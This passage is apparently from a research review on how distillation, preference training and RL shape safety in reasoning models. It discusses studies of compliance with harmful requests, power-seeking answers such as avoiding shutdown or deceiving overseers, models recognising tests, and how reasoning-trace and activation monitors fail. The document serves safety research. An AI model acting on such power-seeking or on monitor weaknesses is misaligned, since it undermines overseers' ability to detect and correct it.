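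The instruction-following model's low rate is harder to interpret. It was rewarded for meeting explicit constraints, such as a word limit, which an answer can do while saying little. If the model responded to harmful requests with vague text that met the constraints, the judge would count the text as safe. In an extreme case of this, Latif and colleagues sampled from Instruct-SFT at a very high temperature; the answers became incoherent, and SORRY-Bench's judge found no compliance. Testing the RL-Zero model on harmless requests of the same kind would show whether it refuses harmful requests or is merely unhelpful.

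The result of comparing Think-SFT with a single RL-Zero model therefore depends on which model and which judge a study uses. The two methods would look about equally safe (8.9% against 10.3%) if the study used the instruction-following model, but RL would look six times as unsafe if it used the general-chat model. With SORRY-Bench's judge, the instruction-following model would look much safer than Think-SFT.

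The closest pair, Think-SFT and the mathematics model, differ by 26 points. This gap can't be attributed to distillation, because the SFT data includes safety examples and the mathematics questions contain nothing comparable. Imitating a reasoning model evidently doesn't guarantee refusals. In the same study, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to reason by imitation and has no safety training on record, gave unsafe answers to 58.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests. The comparison is loose because this model is smaller and has a different base.

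The run suggested earlier, SFT on a teacher's traces for the RL-Zero mathematics questions, would give a much fairer comparison. If the resulting model's unsafe rate also stayed near the base model's, Think-SFT's advantage would have to come from the rest of its data.

### How preference training can weaken refusals

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) suggests a possible reason for the rise after DPO, based on the 7B model from the previous generation, OLMo 2. Before DPO, the model almost never complied with harmful requests that ended in an innocuous instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Afterwards, it complied about 7% of the time.

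To find the cause, they looked for preference pairs that would push the model in the same direction as this change:

1. They ran the SFT model on the old and new answers to a prompt and subtracted the average activation over the old answer from the average over the new one.
2. They did the same for each of the 378,341 preference pairs, subtracting the rejected response from the preferred one.
3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two directions.

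In some of the suspect pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 of the top-ranked pairs and repeating DPO reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it by 78%. This is strong evidence that the pairs contributed to the behaviour, because both runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and changed only the suspect data.

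Ai2 built Olmo 3's preference pairs differently, by pairing a large model's answers with a small model's. The same fault could still occur wherever the large model complied with a harmful request and the small one refused. The data is public, so researchers could repeat the analysis on Olmo 3.

### Power-seeking answers during an RL run

Comparing only the endpoints of an RL run can miss even larger changes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, 13 of them from partway through RL. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid shutdown, gather resources or deceive their overseers. The test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that might draw out such reasoning. GPT-4o scores each response from 0 to 1, and the instrumental rate is the share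 of responses that score at least 0.5.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RL, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| RL, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RL, step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RL, step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RL, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
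| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Training after SFT halved the rate, a net fall of 13 points. The rate first rose, then fell 26 points from the DPO checkpoint during RL. Comparing only the SFT and final checkpoints would miss the rise and underestimate the fall during RL. If Ai2 had stopped RL after 450 steps, which is about as long as many academic RL runs, the same comparison would have shown an increase of more than 10 points.

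The rise in Alparslan and colleagues' data comes mostly at DPO, although they describe an early rise during RL that peaks near step 200. The nine RL checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost the same as the DPO checkpoint. The peak is nine tasks higher than the checkpoint 25 steps earlier and six higher than the next checkpoint. With 76 tasks and this many checkpoints, one could easily be that high by chance.

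The later decline is better supported. From SFT to the final model, 13 tasks dropped below the threshold and three rose above it, a split unlikely to occur by chance (p ≈ 0.02 in a two-sided exact test). The 32B model's rate also fell between the same two stages, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The evidence for both the rise and the fall still rests on one judge, GPT-4o. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses and report that the two judges agreed on 55% of them at step 200 and 88% at the end. They read this as moderate agreement that improves as the outputs become easier to classify. But at nine of the 16 checkpoints, the agreement rate equals the share of responses that GPT-4o did not flag, and at six others it is within three tasks of that share. This is what would happen if Gemini flagged almost nothing. The raw scores for the SFT checkpoint also fit this explanation.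 GPT-4o's average score and the average difference between the two judges are both 0.303, which suggests that Gemini scored nearly every response at zero.

Another concern is that Alparslan and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, although the Think models were trained on far longer traces. In many cases, the judge may have seen only the start of the model's reasoning. If later checkpoints reached a plan later in their reasoning, the rate could fall without any change in their final answers. Rerunning 76 tasks with a higher limit would take little compute.

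They also tested whether overtly harmful wording in some prompts explained the pattern. Removing a direction associated with such wording from the scores left the average at every checkpoint unchanged to three decimal places. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the averages would automatically stay the same if the method centred the scores first. A better reason to doubt the explanation is that every checkpoint received the same prompts.

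### Other changes between stages

Olmo 3 also scored lowest after DPO on a skill that has little to do with refusing. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how well the model tells a source with a coherent account of its methods from one with an incoherent account. The score was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, 0.53 after a first round of RL and 0.61 after a second. RL on checkable problems seems to have made the model more attentive to bad reasoning, but a similar score for spotting fabricated statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout training.

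All these results would mean less if the models behaved better because they recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of test recognition at four stages of Olmo 3. The study used 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and sampled three responses to each. GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). The table gives the share that scored above zero.

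| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Comments about being tested increase mainly at SFT, and increase further during RL only in the 32B model. Almost all of the increase is in responses that scored 1, which means a weak or ambiguous sign. Scores of 2 or 3 were rare in all the models, but most common in the base models. The base models also answered directly while the later ones reasoned first, and longer responses have more room for a passing remark about the situation. The 7B model commented on being tested no more often after RL than after SFT, so these results don't suggest that its late drop in power-seeking answers came from recognizing the test, though a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

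The stages differ more clearly in the models' activations. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts, one describing a real user and the other an evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations between them. The resulting directions were nearly identical after SFT, DPO and RL, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. This fits the earlier evidence that SFT changes a model's internals much more than RL does, but here RL was applied after SFT and DPO. Testing the RL-Zero models would show whether RL also leaves the direction nearly unchanged when applied directly to the base model.

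The effect of steering with these directions grew from stage to stage in the 7B model. But in the 32B model, it was strongest at the base stage, weaker after SFT and DPO, and somewhat stronger again after RL.

### Misalignment from a teacher or from overtraining

A distilled model can pick up a teacher's bad behaviour even when the training text looks harmless. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned a copy of an instruction-tuned model on harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, then used it to teach a fresh copy on benign prompts. They compared SFT on the teacher's text, off-policy distillation on its full next-token probabilities, and on-policy distillation. The student became misaligned under all three, about equally under the two kinds of distillation and less under SFT.

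If the on-policy distillation arm of the six-arm design turned out less safe than Zero-RL, the teacher's own behaviour could be the reason. This risk may be smaller in ordinary reasoning distillation, because its teacher and student usually start from different models. The study has no RL arm, so it can't show whether RL would avoid the problem.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on a narrow task and found broad misalignment consistently in only two. It appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the task. With medical training data, stopping early avoided the resulting untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Longer training made behaviour worse in these runs, whereas the power-seeking rate in Olmo 3 fell as RL went on. Testing only the final checkpoint would therefore exaggerate the harm from narrow fine-tuning and miss the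 higher rate of power-seeking earlier in Olmo 3's RL.

### An audit that groups models by method

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared training methods by grouping released reasoning models and averaging each group's scores. The table gives four of the main results, all measured without adversarial instructions.

| Measure | Instruct | SFT | GRPO | Distilled |
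|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals on short ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals on news after the training cutoff | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

Kini and colleagues conclude that SFT preserves behaviour least, that GRPO increases stereotyping most, and that distilled models stay closer to the instruction-tuned models on some measures. But the three groups contain different models. The SFT group has three s1.1 models and the distilled group has four R1-Distill models, both ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The GRPO group has DeepScaleR-1.5B and two versions of Qwen3-4B.

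The labels don't separate the methods either. The s1.1 models learned from about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, so they are also distilled models. They share a teacher with the R1-Distill models, yet the two groups differ by 22 points in toxicity. In the GRPO group, DeepScaleR started RL from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and Qwen3-4B probably learned to reason through distillation. The baselines are also mismatched, because DeepSeek trained the four R1-Distill models from base models, but the audit compares them with instruction-tuned versions.

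Some of the apparent refusals look like formatting failures. The 1.5B s1.1 model "refused" every short ethics question when the prompt included no examples, and none when it included five. Adding examples would be unlikely to eliminate real refusals so completely, so without them the model probably failed to use the required answer format, "wrong" or "not wrong".

The individual results allow a much better comparison than the averages, because DeepScaleR-1.5B was made by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with RL on mathematics. DeepScaleR-1.5B has a toxicity score of 23.6 and the distilled model has 23.3, so the further RL barely changed toxicity. The 11-point gap between the GRPO and distilled groups therefore comes from the other models in them.

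## Which findings from distilled models should be repeated on RL-trained ones?

The first findings to repeat should be that the opening sentence of a reasoning trace can determine whether a model refuses, and that a distilled model's answer depends on its reasoning. Safety work relies on both, and there are specific reasons to think the training method could change them. Most of the checks below need no new training because suitable pairs of distilled and RL-trained models have already been released.

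### Refusal

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence often determined the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while refusal took shape gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. Another of their experiments suggests that the distilled model's pattern came from the teacher's text. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continue from five opening sentences that the Llama model had written for the identity-theft prompt. For four of the five, the two models' average compliance scores differed by at most 0.13. The fifth scored 0.18 in one model and 0.58 in the other. DeepSeek trained both models on the same samples, so both could have learned which openings lead to a refusal, whereas a zero-RL model never trained on those samples.

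A simpler explanation would apply to any language model. An opening in which the writer is trying to figure out how to commit a crime naturally continues with a method, while one that reports someone else's question naturally continues with a judgement of that question. Running the same openings through the two base models, without any further training, would test this with almost no effort.

The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B has two more weaknesses. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew each model's 32 prompts from that model's own borderline cases, so the two models probably answered different prompts. They also plotted positions as a fraction of the trace, which can make an early decision look gradual when the trace is short. An outcome settled in the second sentence appears at 10% of a 20-sentence trace but at 40% of a five-sentence one.

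Olmo 3 offers the best test. Think-SFT learned to refuse partly by imitating R1's safety traces, without any RL. If its refusals develop gradually, as they do in GPT-OSS, imitating safety examples is enough to produce that pattern. If refusals depend on the first sentence in Think-SFT and Think-DPO but not in the final Think model, RL is the more likely cause. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics adds a case without the safety examples. Its record on harmful requests is mixed, so there should be enough borderline prompts for the test. All the models should get the same prompts.

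The study also tested whether a single direction in the activations controls refusal, as earlier work had found for chat models that answer without reasoning. The team averaged activations over prompts that a model consistently refused, subtracted the average over prompts it consistently answered, and scaled the result to a unit vector $r$. They then removed that direction from each activation $h$:

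$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

This made all four models in the study comply with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in the earlier work. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

The training method seems less likely to matter here, since the result covers GPT-OSS-20B as well as three distilled models. The scoring may also exaggerate the difference from ordinary chat models. Unfinished answers scored zero, the same as refusals, and a model damaged by the intervention may well ramble until it runs out of tokens. Qwen3-8B, one of the four, would allow a cleaner check because it can also answer with thinking switched off. If removing the direction works much better in that mode, with the same weights, the trace makes refusal harder to remove.

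### Does the answer still draw on the reasoning?

Reading a model's reasoning trace is useful for monitoring only if the model's answer depends on the trace's content. *From Reasoning to Answer* studied this in the distilled Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B models. Its first test replaced the reasoning with a line saying the model had finished thinking. Compared with that line, real reasoning raised MATH-500 accuracy by about ten points in the distilled models and about five in the full R1. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, R1 gained very little.

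That is weak evidence that RL makes a model less dependent on its trace, because R1 is far larger than the other models and was trained with a mixture of methods. The mathematics prompts also still asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a model with an empty trace could do its working in the answer. The test therefore measures the benefit of long reasoning over short reasoning.

While the distilled models wrote their answers, the attention of certain middle-layer heads moved along the reasoning trace in step with the answer. It often stopped near a "wait" or "alternatively", roughly where the first complete solution ended. Attention alone doesn't establish that the answer depends on the trace, but altering the activations of a few key reasoning tokens could flip the final answer.

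Some of these heads may reflect the format of R1's responses. R1 often writes up its solution after the trace, and the models distilled from it trained on hundreds of thousands of such responses. A head that follows the trace during the write-up may be helping to copy it. Zero-RL rewards the final answer, which provides no particular incentive to write the solution twice.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Oat-Zero-7B would make a good test because they share a base. Researchers could locate the heads in the distilled model, then see what the same heads do in Oat-Zero-7B and the base. MiMo's SFT and RL-Zero checkpoints would be a useful second pair because their scores are so similar. The activation changes matter more here than the attention maps. They should cover several kinds of task because Yu and colleagues found that RLVR made reasoning more important on some tasks and less on others.

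### Probes fixed before training

Developers can also monitor a model with probes, small classifiers that read its activations to detect something such as a harmful request. A probe trained on one checkpoint may be inaccurate on the next. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of safety probe on two instruction-tuned models, updated the models without using RL, and reapplied the probes unchanged. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, AUC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests. Across all the updates, probes for private information were the most fragile and probes for refusal the least. In the repair experiment, realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 stale cases.

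In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) provide some evidence on RL by testing checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code on a short memory task. The model reads ten names paired with ten words, followed by filler text, and then has to recall the word paired with one of the names. Over 2,400 steps of RL on programming, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The performance of a probe refitted at each checkpoint to read the correct word from the activations showed no trend.

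The evidence is too weak to conclude that the model kept the information and stopped using it. The fall in recall is about two standard errors if each figure comes from 300 independent trials. The probe result covers only five checkpoints. With five points, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the scores rise or fall in perfect order, so a moderate decline could easily go undetected. Ravulapalli and Chadha themselves caution that a non-significant trend doesn't show that the information stayed constant.

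A second measurement in the same study did find a decline. During RL on a coding reward, the accuracy of a refitted probe fell from 0.864 to 0.792, while that of a probe frozen at the base model fell to 0.714. The frozen probe's error rate therefore roughly doubled, and refitting recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The reported p-values imply seven checkpoints, which makes a trend easier to detect.

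A monitor trained before RL should therefore be checked again afterwards, even if the RL was unrelated to what it monitors. Duan's label-free repair is worth trying, although it might not recover the part of the loss that refitting couldn't.

Heidari and colleagues, by contrast, found that a direction for recognizing tests barely moved when RL followed SFT and DPO in Olmo 3. Starting RL from the base model may be more disruptive, or some kinds of information may be more stable than others. Researchers could train several safety probes on the Olmo 3 7B base and apply them unchanged to Think-SFT and the RL-Zero models. They could also train probes on Think-SFT and apply them to the later Think checkpoints to see how long a monitor keeps working in a more typical pipeline.

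### An attempted check that used the wrong kind of model

A trace is also less useful for monitoring if the model has settled on its answer before it starts explaining. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for this in three distilled Qwen models across 11 languages. (This is a different team from the one behind Dr. GRPO.) They cut traces off at various points and made the model answer immediately. If $a(r)$ is accuracy when the model sees a fraction $r$ of its trace, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers that the visible text already contains, their latent reasoning score is

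$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,(1 - g(r))\,dr$$

The distilled 32B model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili on grade-school problems. On competition problems, scores were close to zero in every language.

To test whether this was specific to distilled models, Liu and colleagues added two models from the same 32B base, an instruction-tuned one and "Nemotron-32B", which they describe as RL-trained. The table shows the English results on grade-school problems.

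| Model | Accuracy, averaged over cuts | Answer already in the trace | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron-32B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Nemotron-32B often produced the answer in the first fifth of its trace and then kept generating text. Liu and colleagues present this as overthinking in RL models.

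But the paper Liu and colleagues cite for Nemotron-32B describes a model trained by imitation. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) reports supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 base models on 3.2 million solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, plus examples of using code and of choosing between solutions. It describes no RL stage. Unless Liu and colleagues used a different Nemotron model from the one they cite, their RL control is another distilled model.

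The question they asked therefore remains open, but their comparison shows how much two distilled models from the same base can differ. Moshkov and colleagues used 5.5 million examples and six passes, while DeepSeek used 800,000 examples and two or three passes. They also used two teachers, one of which DeepSeek did not use. A researcher who compared either model with a single RL-trained one could easily have mistaken the effect of such differences for an effect of RL.

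The score also depends on how long a model continues after finding the answer. Suppose two models work through a problem in the same ten sentences and state the answer in the tenth. One stops there, while the other writes 40 more sentences checking it. If accuracy rises steadily from 0.2 with no trace to 1 at the tenth sentence, the first model scores 0.6. For the second, only the first fifth of the trace counts, so it scores $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. This is about the size of the gap in the table, even though both models found the answer in the same way.

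Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and the DAPO model would be real zero-RL controls from the same base. A fair rerun would measure the cuts in sentences up to the first statement of the answer, so that later checking doesn't affect the score.

### Features for "wait" and for styles of thinking

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that make R1-Distill-Llama-8B more or less likely to write "wait", a word that often introduces a second look at the problem. They trained a crosscoder on the model and its base, then estimated each feature's contribution at the token just before a "wait":

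$$m_j \approx f_j\,(d_j \cdot \nabla_a M)$$

Here $M$ is the total probability of the "wait" tokens, $a$ is the model's activation, $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is the vector it writes to the distilled model. The estimate is approximately how much $M$ would fall without feature $j$.

The team steered with each of the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring features on a single prompt, a request for three primes that add up to 100. Several features that suppress "wait" had distinctive effects, such as making the model restart, express uncertainty or recall irrelevant facts. Strengthening features that promote "wait" often made the model repeat only that word.

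Some of this may come from the size of the added vector, which at the highest setting was 1.5 times as long as the model's own activation. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful comparison. The team also steered with four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, at that strength but only for the first 100 tokens. Accuracy was 81% without steering. It stayed between 79% and 84% with three of the features and fell to 61% with the fourth. All four made answers 21% to 45% longer.

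Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on the distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They report features for self-reflection, deduction, considering alternatives and drawing contrasts. Adding one feature made a model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?" Adding another made it continue the sequence 16, 32, 48 briefly and without reconsidering.

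To test whether such features cause the reasoning, they removed those active on words such as "wait" and "therefore". This made the distilled model much less likely to produce those words and barely affected the base model. But every feature they removed had a longer decoder vector in the distilled model than in the base, so the removal was bound to take more away from the distilled model. They also suggest that larger distilled models may have more features of their own, because the 14B model differed from the two smaller ones. But DeepSeek built the 14B model on a general Qwen2.5 base and the smaller two on mathematical bases, which could equally explain the difference.

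These findings are the most likely to look different after zero-RL. Both studies identify reasoning by looking for particular words, which the models distilled from R1 learned from its outputs. Half the text used to train Baek and Tegmark's crosscoder also came from R1's traces. A zero-RL model might check its work just as carefully but use different words, or not write that it is checking. In the earlier crosscoder comparison, RL also added far fewer model-specific features than SFT did, although the method may have exaggerated the gap.

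MiMo's SFT and RL-Zero checkpoints are the best pair for these studies. Researchers could train one crosscoder on the two models and their base, using text from both models, and label passages by what the reasoning does rather than by its vocabulary. To repeat Baek and Tegmark's 14B result, they could use SimpleRL-Zoo's RL-trained model from the same base, but its answers may be too short to show distinct styles of thinking.

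### Reasoning length and human difficulty

De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models write longer traces for problems that take people longer. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven tasks. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether distilled models keep this property. They correlated the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of human response time on six kinds of problem. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its six distilled students and 0.53 for instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes. They conclude that human-like effort emerges from RL and that imitation does not pass it on.

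The study can't support a conclusion that strong, because R1 is its only RL-trained reasoning model and has about ten times as many parameters as the largest student. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.56 without R1's reasoning training, which means much of the match exists without that training. Hu and colleagues also treat the instruction-tuned models as the students' starting points, but DeepSeek trained five of the six from base models.

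Their explanation of the drop has a mathematical problem too. They propose that distillation multiplies the length of a model's output by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. If it did so on every problem, the correlation would stay exactly the same, because

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log C + 0.89$$

and adding a constant to every value doesn't affect a correlation. The figure of 2.44 comes from a regression on average tokens relative to accuracy, which can't show how a model's length varies between individual problems.

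Part of the drop may come from how the team generated the answers. They always chose the most likely next token, which can trap reasoning models in repetitive loops that add tokens unrelated to difficulty. Arthur (2026) compared this method with averaging many sampled answers in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, using a task where people choose the better explanation for two events. Sampling raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. R1's small gain was not significant. If distilled models loop more often than R1, sampling would narrow the gap Hu and colleagues found.

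Arthur's results also show that RL doesn't guarantee a close match. Without sampling, Qwen3-32B, which went through RL, had a correlation of 0.23, only slightly above DeepSeek-V3's 0.20. Both are lower than Hu and colleagues' correlations, partly because Arthur used a different task and controlled for problem length, which strongly predicts how long people take. Longer traces don't necessarily weaken the match either. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models didn't affect it.

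A better test would compare R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and the DAPO model, averaging many samples and controlling for problem length. It would need at least two RL models, because the details of the loss affect the length of an RL-trained model's answers.

### Which checks to run first

The ranking below is based on how likely a finding is to change with the training method and how much safety work depends on it. Both are rough judgements. Findings about the "wait" and thinking-style features are very likely to change, but they rank low because few safety measures depend on them so far.

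| Rank | Finding | Chance that the method changes it | Safety work that depends on it | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first sentence can settle refusal | High | Refusal training; defences against planted reasoning | Olmo 3 Think-SFT, Think-DPO, Think and RL-Zero |
| 2 | The answer draws on the trace | Fairly high | Monitoring of written reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Oat-Zero-7B; MiMo SFT and RL-Zero |
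| 3 | Fine-tuning makes fixed probes stale | Medium, mainly in how fast | Monitoring of activations | Olmo 3 base, Think-SFT and RL-Zero |
| 4 | The model can know the answer before writing it | Unclear | Monitoring of written reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DAPO |
| 5 | A single refusal direction fits reasoning models less well | Fairly low | Defences against tampering with open models | Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off; Olmo 3 Think checkpoints |
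| 6 | Certain features control "wait" and styles of thinking | High | Some work on steering reasoning | MiMo SFT and RL-Zero |
| 7 | Distillation weakens the match with human difficulty | Medium | Very little | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DAPO |

### From small RL models to frontier systems

A finding that holds for Oat-Zero-7B may still not hold for a frontier system. Most of the open zero-RL models were trained on self-contained problems, mainly in mathematics. Frontier developers also use RL to train agents that work through long tasks with tools. An agent's next action can depend on files, search results and test output as well as its own reasoning, so an experiment that edits the reasoning would have to hold those other inputs fixed. Reliable rewards are also harder to write for such tasks than for problems with known answers, so flawed rewards, and the uninformative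 reasoning that Yan and Hewitt found after training on them, are a bigger concern.

Safety results in Olmo 3 varied so much with the reward and the length of training that a short RL run on mathematics would be a poor guide even to the other Olmo 3 RL models. Frontier models also usually go through supervised training before RL, so a finding that matters for safety should be tested both on zero-RL models and on models trained with SFT and then RL.

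NVIDIA has released a much larger pair of models that could be used to test whether a result from a 7B model holds at a larger scale. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists SFT and RL checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra, together with the data for both stages and the RL recipe. But the models' training focused on olympiad mathematics, so they can't be used to study what happens when RL trains a model to act over many steps in an environment that responds to it.
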